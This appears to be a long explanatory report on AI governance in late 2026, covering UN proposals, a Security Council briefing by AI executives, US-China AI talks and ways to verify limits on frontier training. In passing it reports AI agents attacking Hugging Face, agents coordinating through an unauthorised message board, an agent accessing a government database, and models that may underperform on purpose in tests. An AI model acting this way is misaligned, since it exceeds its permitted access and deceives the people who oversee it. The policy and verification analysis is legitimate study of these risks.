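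Guterres replied that his office has two powers, to speak out and to bring countries together. A supporter of UN action can add that an agreement doesn't always need an outside enforcer. In the worked example, the only penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing again, which is enough if cheating is likely to be detected quickly. The UN could host the negotiations and leave that penalty to the states involved. This argument works well for two rivals of similar strength, but it is weaker for small countries, which were never in the race and so can't threaten to resume it.

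Checks also cost money, and Lederer reports that the UN has serious financial problems, largely because the United States hasn't paid its dues. A week before the press conference, Langrand (2026) reported in a Geneva newsletter that the UN's labour agency was cutting 73 jobs as the US withheld funding. Guterres said that the UN had kept up its activities with fewer resources. But inspecting advanced data centres would be new, specialised work, and the UN probably couldn't pay for it without new contributions.

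A second complaint is that he proposed no concrete rule. He didn't say which systems need stronger safeguards, how large a risk is too large, or who would decide. Almost any government could endorse guardrails that put human dignity at the centre and then change nothing. The July request for common safety baselines also lacked these details.

In his defence, Guterres promised that the UN would "continue to explore practical ideas and approaches in the immediate days ahead". He may also have been wise to hold back, since the leading countries could easily have rejected a limit that the UN announced before they had talked. He was somewhat more specific on 24 November, when he asked for common ways to evaluate and verify risks and for "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These requests still only describe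 what rules should do, so they only partly answer the objection, which was fair in September.

The UN is divided, and the United States, which has the strongest AI industry, objects to its involvement. Six days after the press conference, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). A coordinated slowdown without the United States would be isolated in the sense Guterres warned about.

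Supporters of action through the UN can point out that divided countries still reach agreements there. Langrand reports that in early September negotiators worked past midnight and struck a "hard-fought agreement" on the way forward for autonomous weapons. But the agreement only covered how to proceed, and Guterres had wanted a finished treaty on these weapons by the end of 2026.

Guterres has a better answer in his first step, which doesn't depend on the UN. He asked the countries at the frontier of AI to talk to each other and agree on some limits. The Trump administration preferred deals between sovereign countries to global governance, and Trump had already raised the subject of AI guardrails with Xi. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore satisfy both Trump and Guterres, provided it wasn't presented as the UN's idea.

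## The General Assembly and the Security Council take up AI, 21 to 23 September

Trump returned to AI on Monday 21 September, the day before he and Guterres both addressed the General Assembly. In a Truth Social post that Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) quotes at length, he called the fear of AI "more of a Hoax" than climate change or the Russia and Ukraine investigations of his first term. He wrote that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet, and that he would not stifle its growth.

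He also claimed that "the same people" who had predicted mass deaths from global warming were now saying that AI would kill everyone. Most of that month's warnings came from people who build AI, not from climate scientists. Even if they were the same people, a wrong climate forecast would be little evidence about whether a company can control its models.

A week earlier, Trump had written that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. He now added the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies, which he said would "rein things in if we have to". He thus accepted that AI might need restraint, but prosecutors can do little about a model that escapes against its developer's wishes. Trump also promised to encourage "SUPER INTELLIGENCE". According to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic had no alignment plan for that kind of AI.

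### Trump and Guterres address the Assembly

Trump's speech on 22 September repeated much of the post. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes him as saying of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He said the Department of Justice would now "watch it closely" and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council much the same a year earlier, but governments give more weight to a president's own speech to the Assembly.

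Guterres gave his last address to the Assembly that day. He presented AI as one of four "great tests of power", alongside war, climate change and inequality, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). He said power was passing from governments to a handful of companies and individuals, and from humans to machines. This gave governments a reason to act that doesn't depend on forecasts of catastrophe, because a president who doubts that AI will ever escape human control may still dislike losing authority to a few companies.

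Guterres then asked the countries leading in AI to tell one another about new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards, Slodkowski reports. He also called on the assembled leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to work towards "a multilateral AI risk management framework".

This went further than his press conference of 16 September. He had suggested then that the leading countries open a channel, share what they knew and agree on a few guardrails, and had said only that a slowdown might become necessary. Now he also wanted them to test AI systems together. For example, American and Chinese experts could run the same hacking test on their own countries' models and compare results. That would give both governments some shared facts, although the hacking tests under Trump's June order are classified.

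The word "pacing" came from the industry, where it appeared in the July statement by AI company employees and in Amodei's essay. Guterres used it carefully, since a government can "advance the conditions" for pacing without slowing anybody down, for instance by paying for research on verification. He set no speed limit and named no date or level of risk at which development should slow.

The framework was the most ambitious of his requests. A risk management framework normally sets out how to identify and measure dangers and what to do when they reach a certain level. On 16 September Guterres had wanted countries to agree on when powerful systems need stronger safeguards, and a framework is a natural place to record that agreement. He developed the idea in November.

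Guterres urged AI rivals to cooperate as the Cold War powers had done "to manage shared existential risks". The comparison is partly encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 while still enemies. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both of them the year before, and governments owned all the weapons. In 2026 private companies owned the leading AI systems, and one of the two main governments called the danger a hoax.

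Nearly 130 leaders had gathered in New York, but President Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington to meet Trump. The leaders of India, Germany and South Africa were also absent.

### Other governments in New York

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. But governments had different problems in mind when they discussed it.

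President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine warned that AI might soon decide what happens on the battlefield and said, "we need peace before we reach that point." Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, cite Kentaro Toyama, an information technology professor, who said that a Russian drone, apparently using AI, had chosen its own target the month before and killed three Ukrainians. Such a weapon can do exactly what its owner wants, so the danger is different from the loss of control that Amodei feared. Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can address this danger, because both exclude military AI.

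On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australia has none of the leading AI companies, so its own laws on AI development could hardly have prevented this. The case supports Guterres's claim that national action is essential but not enough.

### France convenes the Security Council

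France, which held the Security Council's rotating monthly presidency, convened a meeting on AI and international security on 23 September. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. The Council had discussed AI in each of the three previous years, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control.

A European diplomat told Reuters that such risks "fall squarely within the Security Council's mandate", and that the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war. France added that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Both arguments concern international peace, which is the Council's responsibility under the UN Charter, and neither depends on the claim that AI could wipe out humanity.

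The Council also had new evidence from within the UN. As the Assembly opened, the Scientific Panel published its own account of the July attack on Hugging Face, describing how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Governments that distrusted the companies could rely on the Panel's account instead.

Four speakers briefed the Council before its members spoke. According to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), a French official had said that Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, would speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, and then Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face by video.

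*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese news report (尚 and 谭, 2026), lists no Chinese company among the invited speakers. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, two of China's leading AI developers, briefed the Council, which heard from three American companies and a Canadian scientist. Its members therefore got no first-hand account of what Chinese developers see in their own models. Such evidence might have mattered to Beijing, which had called Amodei's proposal fearmongering.

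### What the four speakers asked for

Bengio made the most demanding requests. He told members in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. He said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, and to require liability insurance.

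The words "safe to train" matter because a check just before release can miss experimental models, like those that attacked Hugging Face. But a developer cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from smaller or earlier models. If regulators insisted on strong proof, licensing could stop frontier training until researchers got much better at alignment. Bengio's principle implies that this would be right. The Trump administration would certainly disagree, and its June order expressly avoids mandatory licensing.

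Insurance would give companies a financial reason to be careful, since insurers could charge riskier developers more. It would work less well for the worst disasters, which no insurer could afford to cover.

Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Trump's adviser David Sacks had made the same point ten days earlier and told the companies to agree among themselves. Bengio thought governments should impose the rules rather than count on such an agreement. He published the speech on his website, and its requests go well beyond what the Scientific Panel may put in a report.

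He also said he understood the distrust of people who suspected the warnings were a marketing stunt, but that many independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. That validation is good evidence that the incidents happened, but weaker evidence for his statement that the dangers are "real and imminent", which also depends on what more capable systems will do. He acknowledged that the future "remains uncertain and debated".

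Altman agreed that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for common standards for measuring AI's capabilities and risks, fast reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for governments, experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another.

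Bengio wanted independent experts to judge the evidence, but Xinhua reports no such condition from Altman. If Altman applied his test strictly, OpenAI might soon have to slow down, given the doubts its chief scientist had expressed that month.

Altman also told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026) and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them. This fits poorly with his proposal of 30 November, which gave governments no role.

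Amodei told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He also described its benefits, including Anthropic's discovery of a molecular machine that might become a new tool for editing genes. He proposed three kinds of international cooperation:

- **Narrow agreements** that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
- **Evaluation and verification systems**, so that states can assess frontier models and check whether others are keeping their commitments.
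- **Common testing standards** for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

The ban on biological weapons is probably the easiest to agree on. An international convention has prohibited them since the 1970s, and in 2025 Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with it. But the convention has no inspectors, so a new promise about AI would be just as hard to check unless countries also adopted Amodei's second proposal.

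Amodei's three requests did not include the slowdown he had called for eleven days earlier. He may have left it out because the United States would have rejected it at once. A slowdown would also need testing and verification, so he could ask for those without giving up his larger aim.

Delangue, speaking for the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, wanted stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing AI incidents. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Investigators could use these much as they use an aircraft's flight recorder. Traces can also contain private data and working attack methods, so any rule would have to specify who may read them.

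Unlike the other executives, he thought the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers have better systems than defenders and a few companies or countries have far more capable AI than everybody else. He recommended open-source AI to spread the technology more widely. This advice suits Hugging Face's business, since the company hosts open models. Open models would help a hospital that needs better defences, but attackers can download them too.

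Delangue also warned against science-fiction imagery and talk that treats AI as human, because both could frighten the public and distort decisions. Barrot, however, compared AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

All four speakers wanted companies to disclose AI incidents more fully. Three disagreed with Delangue's emphasis on openness or did not share it, and only Bengio asked for licences. Governments could still agree on what counts as an incident and who should be told about it.

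### What governments told the Council

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. In 2025 he had dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. This time he objected to the proposed remedies, an argument that could hold even if the risk is real. That position is easier to defend than Trump's claim of a "hoax", but it leaves open what should reduce the risk instead.

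He also said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. That position allows talks and perhaps the exchange of warnings. Washington and Beijing were already discussing a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was mainly concerned with access to technology. He said every country should be free to choose its own AI, and warned against forcing states to take sides in a "petty us-vs.-them clique", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and called on countries to promote open-source models, which is also the strategy of China's AI companies. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises China's position as support for shared global governance.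 Such support is easy to give while nobody proposes a specific limit on Chinese developers.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks meant first of all keeping AI under human control. But he wanted each state to set its own controls and any international dialogue to be between governments and by consensus. Under those terms, a single government could block an agreement, and AI companies would not take part in the talks.

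France sought the largest role for the UN. Barrot said AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's capacity to understand, assess and control the risks. This was an argument for pacing AI development, though he did not propose a specific limit. He urged countries to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and create a global governance mechanism.

Barrot also said the world "must now regulate AI" as it had once regulated the atom. That precedent is less encouraging than he implied. The General Assembly set up an atomic energy commission in January 1946, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control. The International Atomic Energy Agency was not established until 1957, when both countries already had hydrogen bombs.

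Liberia, one of the Council's ten elected members, has no frontier AI company and no veto. Its ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned against letting "the cost of today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Countries like Liberia would share the harm from a global AI disaster but have almost no influence over the companies that might cause it.

### Britain's plan for the G20

British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband endorsed the AI executives' warnings, which Guterres had only asked governments to take seriously. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," Miliband said. He wanted governments to make companies more transparent and to prepare for AI accidents, and he argued that people would get AI's full benefits only with proper regulation.

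Britain planned to pursue this outside the UN. Miliband said it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development. The prime minister had also promised the Assembly that Britain would drive international action on frontier AI.

The G20 has some advantages over the Security Council. Its members include the United States and China, its leaders meet every year, and it is small enough for real negotiation. An agreement there wouldn't require the Trump administration to accept a larger role for the UN. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members, so an American or Chinese refusal would be almost as damaging as a veto. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain could lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs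 American and Chinese support.

Kratsios had also objected to new global governance in general, not just to governance by the UN. Britain may therefore do better with common testing methods, which each country could apply under its own laws, than with anything resembling an international regulator.

Two months later the plan was still vague. A member of Parliament asked whether the British presidency would cover the security of AI models, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore replied on 27 November that AI would be "at the heart" of the presidency and that details would follow the G20's Miami summit, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He mentioned opportunities and risks but did not commit to covering any of the three subjects.

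### Why the Council could listen but not legislate

The meeting of 23 September was a briefing. Neither Xinhua nor Borenstein and Peltz report a vote, resolution, joint statement or new duty for any company or state. The executives put their requests on the record before the governments that could act on them, and those governments had to state their positions. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

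The Council's procedures make a hearing fairly easy to arrange. The country holding the presidency can propose a topic, and rule 39 of the Council's rules of procedure allows members to invite anyone they consider competent to supply information. If somebody objects, the Council holds a procedural vote, which no member can veto. France could therefore bring Altman and Amodei before the Council even if the United States disagreed with its views on AI.

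The United States and China also had little to lose by attending. Listening to Bengio didn't oblige either of them to change a law, and both could use the meeting to promote their own approach. A binding limit on frontier AI, however, would require each to let the Council restrict its own companies while trusting the other to comply. Either country, or Russia, could veto such a resolution.

The Council can also issue a presidential statement, which is not binding, but all fifteen members have to agree to it. The United States opposes global governance and Russia insists on national control, so any statement would probably have to be very general.

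The Council has made rules for every country before, when its permanent members wanted to restrain others. In 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution did not limit the permanent members' own nuclear arsenals. A similar resolution could require states to stop such groups from using AI to build biological weapons, which is close to Amodei's first proposal. Rules on how OpenAI or DeepSeek trains its next model would be much harder to pass, because they would restrict American and Chinese companies, and each government wants its own companies to win.

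## US and Chinese talks on AI risk and the problem of checking a slowdown

The United States and China, the two countries that could do most to slow frontier AI, were also talking outside the UN. On 23 September, the day Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council, President Xi Jinping began a three-day visit to Washington. By early December he and Trump had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither had accepted a limit on AI development, and compliance with one would be hard to check.

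### Talks before Xi's visit

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former officials argued in July 2026 that the talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could learn the same about the United States, so both sides have a reason to disclose little.

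Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose view of the AI race was much like Trump's, led the US side in the talks. About a week before Guterres's press conference, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

It is unclear whether the lower-level meeting on AI risk planned for mid-September took place. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) describes economic and trade talks and adds only that the teams also discussed AI. According to *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026), Bessent called the meeting a "very successful engagement" on both subjects and said they had discussed setting up a formal AI dialogue. This may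 not have been the planned meeting, because the officials were senior and trade was their main business.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington

On 26 September both governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American version from a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version. Because the two accounts match, these are the best-established results of the autumn.

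The visit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), although the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*, a blog post from the Institute for Security and Technology, that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement. American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met.

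The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, while China's announcement used "AI". The White House also seems to apply its term to AI in general, not just to superintelligence in the usual sense. That could matter if the two sides ever have to decide which systems an agreement covers.

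An incident channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. Suppose an experimental American model escapes its developer's control and breaks into a Chinese bank's computers. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed the explanation.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had disclosed who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a technical accident could still look like an attack. Each government also has a reason to withhold a warning, since sending one reveals that one of its companies has lost control of something.

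Trump and Xi had agreed to the contact that Guterres wanted and to exchange some information, but not to common guardrails. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). According to China's account of the talks, Xi told him that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (reported in Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

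### The Shenzhen meeting in November

Bessent described a fuller agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes noted that China's public summary listed neither subject. Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

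Trump and Xi then met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm personal relations and continuing friction over chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which carries the Chinese state news agency's account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump again opposed global regulation of AI at the wider summit.

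The most specific result comes from Bessent alone. He told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account includes Xi's general remark about human control but no agreement on military use.

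If Bessent is right, the promise goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not define a major military action or say how much a human has to do. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in each decision but might not catch a mistake.

The evidence for a broader deal is weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's interview confirms this, and nobody has published the guardrails.

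It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place separately from the Shenzhen summit. The governments had announced no date for it by 17 November, and The Korea Times had taken the September wording to refer to the summit. If that reading is right, one hour had to cover AI, trade, Iran and Taiwan, which left no time to compare test methods in detail.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so AI could easily become one more item to bargain over.

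### How far ahead is the United States?

Trump had said in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", which is true of computing power. Epoch AI's "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

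This compares two sites, not two countries, so it doesn't mean China has 7% of America's total. The Scientific Panel's broader estimate, that the US has about 75% of top AI supercomputing power, is based on location, so it misses the computing power Chinese companies have rented abroad.

Epoch AI attributes the gap to chips, not electricity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy to do the same work. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". He said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own.

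The American lead in models is much shorter. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, even though China has far less computing power. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, and their shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to use each one efficiently. The gap could be larger than it looks, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Neither government can measure the other country's unreleased models from outside, so each has to guess how far ahead or behind it is.

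### Racing with a lead, or spending it

Bessent argued that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. On this view, the US should build the strongest systems first and use them to protect itself, and a slowdown would reduce that protection.

Amodei used the same lead to argue for a slowdown, since a country that is ahead has time to spare for safety. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries normally progress at the same speed. If American companies stop while China continues, China catches up in six months. If they go at half speed, China catches up in a year, during which the Americans make six months' worth of normal progress. Either way, American companies gain six extra months for safety work before losing the lead.

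A lead of some months therefore allows a delay of about the same length. If the United States slowed down alone for the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for, China would probably overtake it, so his proposal depends heavily on an arrangement with China.

The calculation could be too pessimistic if Chinese developers rely partly on copying American ones, since they would also slow down once there was less to copy. It could also be too optimistic, because AI that speeds up AI research might turn a small Chinese lead into a large one before the Americans could respond.

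Trump's claim that limits help China, like the companies' own argument from competition, is much weaker against small measures than against a long slowdown. A rule requiring two weeks of safety tests before each release would delay the product by two weeks at most, and the company could continue its research during the tests. Reporting accidents takes hardly any time. A joint limit would answer his objection only if each country could check whether the other was complying.

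### Counting chips

Most research on verification assumes that an agreement would limit computing power. A finished AI model is a file that someone can copy in secret, but training one requires thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or secret data centres. Satellite images and customs data require little or no cooperation from the suspected country, inspections require its consent, and some other methods work only if the chips have special features.

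Governments could start by recording how many advanced chips each factory makes and who buys them. If a company had bought 50,000 chips but could show inspectors only 30,000, it would have to explain where the rest were. Export records would reveal large purchases of foreign chips.

These records would miss smuggled chips and any that a country makes at home and doesn't declare. The domestic gap would grow as Huawei increases production, because American export records cover only what China buys from abroad. An agreement would eventually need inspectors in Chinese chip factories, and China would presumably demand the same access to the factories that supply Nvidia. A chip count also can't show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, since the same chips can do both.

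American export controls complicate this further. They create useful records, but they also give Chinese buyers a reason to hide their purchases. Beijing might refuse to provide a register of every chip in China just because officials in Washington could use it to look for illegal sales.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, see how they are connected and check what they are running. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to check what the chips are running without watching every chip all the time. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots fit the record.

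Inspectors can use a fairly small sample of chips. If 1% of the chips at a site were used in a forbidden run, checking 100 at random gives a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance. These figures assume that the owner can't swap the chips or erase the evidence before the inspectors arrive.

Inspections would miss any data centre that the inspectors don't know about. They also risk espionage, since a foreign inspector might learn how a company trains its models or even steal one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent ways to check compliance while protecting such secrets, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. But they warned that some of the technology still had to be built or thoroughly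 tested.

### Power use and satellite images

Large data centres are hard to hide. They need power lines, substations and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph during construction, and an electricity company will notice a customer that uses as much power as a town.

Biden's order required companies to report training runs once they reached a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the practical speed of Nvidia's older H100. With cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts. A foreign government would almost certainly notice a new building of that size, though it might mistake its purpose.

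Power use gives only a rough measure of computing. Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, so 40 megawatts would probably support less computing at a Chinese site than at an American one. An analyst who doesn't know which chips a site uses could misjudge its computing by a large factor. Satellite images can't distinguish training from ordinary use, and both methods could miss chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity.

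A developer could also divide the work among several small sites. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues trained small language models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality. Frontier models are far larger, so the result doesn't prove that a secret project could train one this way. But inspectors can't assume that all the chips will be in one place.

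### Reports and whistleblowers

Governments could require companies to report large training runs in advance, then exchange those reports with each other. Inspectors could compare the reports with chip records and power bills. Reporting would also make cheating clearer, because a company that left out a run couldn't later claim that it had misunderstood the rules.

Reports don't show whether a company is lying. A company could also stay within the letter of the rule by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones or, if the rule counts only initial training, by doing more of the work afterward. A good rule would count the total computing that goes into a model, including what is used to generate its training data.

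Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites cannot see, such as a falsified report or an order to hide a model from inspectors. A secret frontier project would need engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom could expose it. Jacob Coxon's resignation shows that some AI researchers will give up a job to warn the public, though he was not exposing a broken agreement.

Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States than in China, where anyone who passed information about a strategic technology to foreigners would risk a very long prison sentence. China might therefore object that whistleblowers would expose American cheating more often than its own. Some tips would be mistaken or malicious, and inspectors would need the right to visit sites to check them. As AI does more of the work at AI companies, a secret project may need fewer people, which would leave fewer potential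 witnesses.

No single method is reliable, but combining several weak ones raises the chance of catching a cheat. If three independent checks each have a 40% chance of catching one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78%. In the worked example of two rivals, that would be enough to deter cheating if the two were equal, but deterring a country that was behind required a chance of more than 90%. But real checks are not fully independent, because a well-hidden underground site could defeat satellites, power monitoring and inspections at once.

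### When better algorithms replace chips

Every method that looks for chips or electricity can also miss progress from better algorithms, which are methods of training or running a model that get the same ability from fewer operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that better algorithms, not more computing, had accounted for most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. In Anthropic's "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), Kaplan disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier.

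A limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have allowed some of the most capable models in the world. Outsiders would not have known this, because public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Kaplan's account is first-hand evidence about Anthropic's models, but other companies may rely more on computing.

"A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts today would take about 4,800 chips and 7 megawatts next year. The year after, it would take about 800 chips and little more than one megawatt, and a developer could hide that many chips in an ordinary office building. Negotiators could lower the limit each year, but it would soon cover many universities and small companies, and inspectors would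 have far more sites to check.

Algorithms are also much harder to control than chips, because a researcher can memorize a new training method and take it abroad without any customs record. This weakens the case for relying on export controls to preserve America's lead, since a Chinese company that learns a better method can partly make up for having fewer chips.

A limit on computing would still slow AI somewhat. Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need chips to test new methods. Limiting the total computing power a company can use for research might therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms, while a limit on each training run would not. But the total limit would be more intrusive, because inspectors would have to separate research from work for customers.

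Governments could instead limit what models are able to do. For example, they could agree that if a model can take over a well-defended network, the company must stop developing it until the company has shown that people can control it. This rule would apply no matter how few chips the company had used. Enforcing it would require inspectors with access to unreleased models, tests that both countries trust, and some way to detect a model that deliberately performs badly on them. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange testing methods in Shenzhen, which would be a sensible start, but neither government has announced that they did.

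## From a warning to a proposed framework, October to December 2026

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks. He had been asking for common rules since the summer and now set a deadline for them. He had just over five weeks left in office, the Security Council could not agree on his successor, and the White House had settled for voluntary promises from AI companies.

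### The call from Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados co-hosted the summit in Bridgetown, the Barbadian capital. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. Guterres asked states to "develop within the next year a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework", backed by independent oversight, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He had set no deadline when he first mentioned such a framework to the General Assembly on 22 September.

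Guterres also worded the request more weakly. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that the call "from Bridgetown" was for states to "begin discussions". A government could do that by attending one meeting. Guterres will have been out of office for nearly eleven months when the one-year deadline expires.

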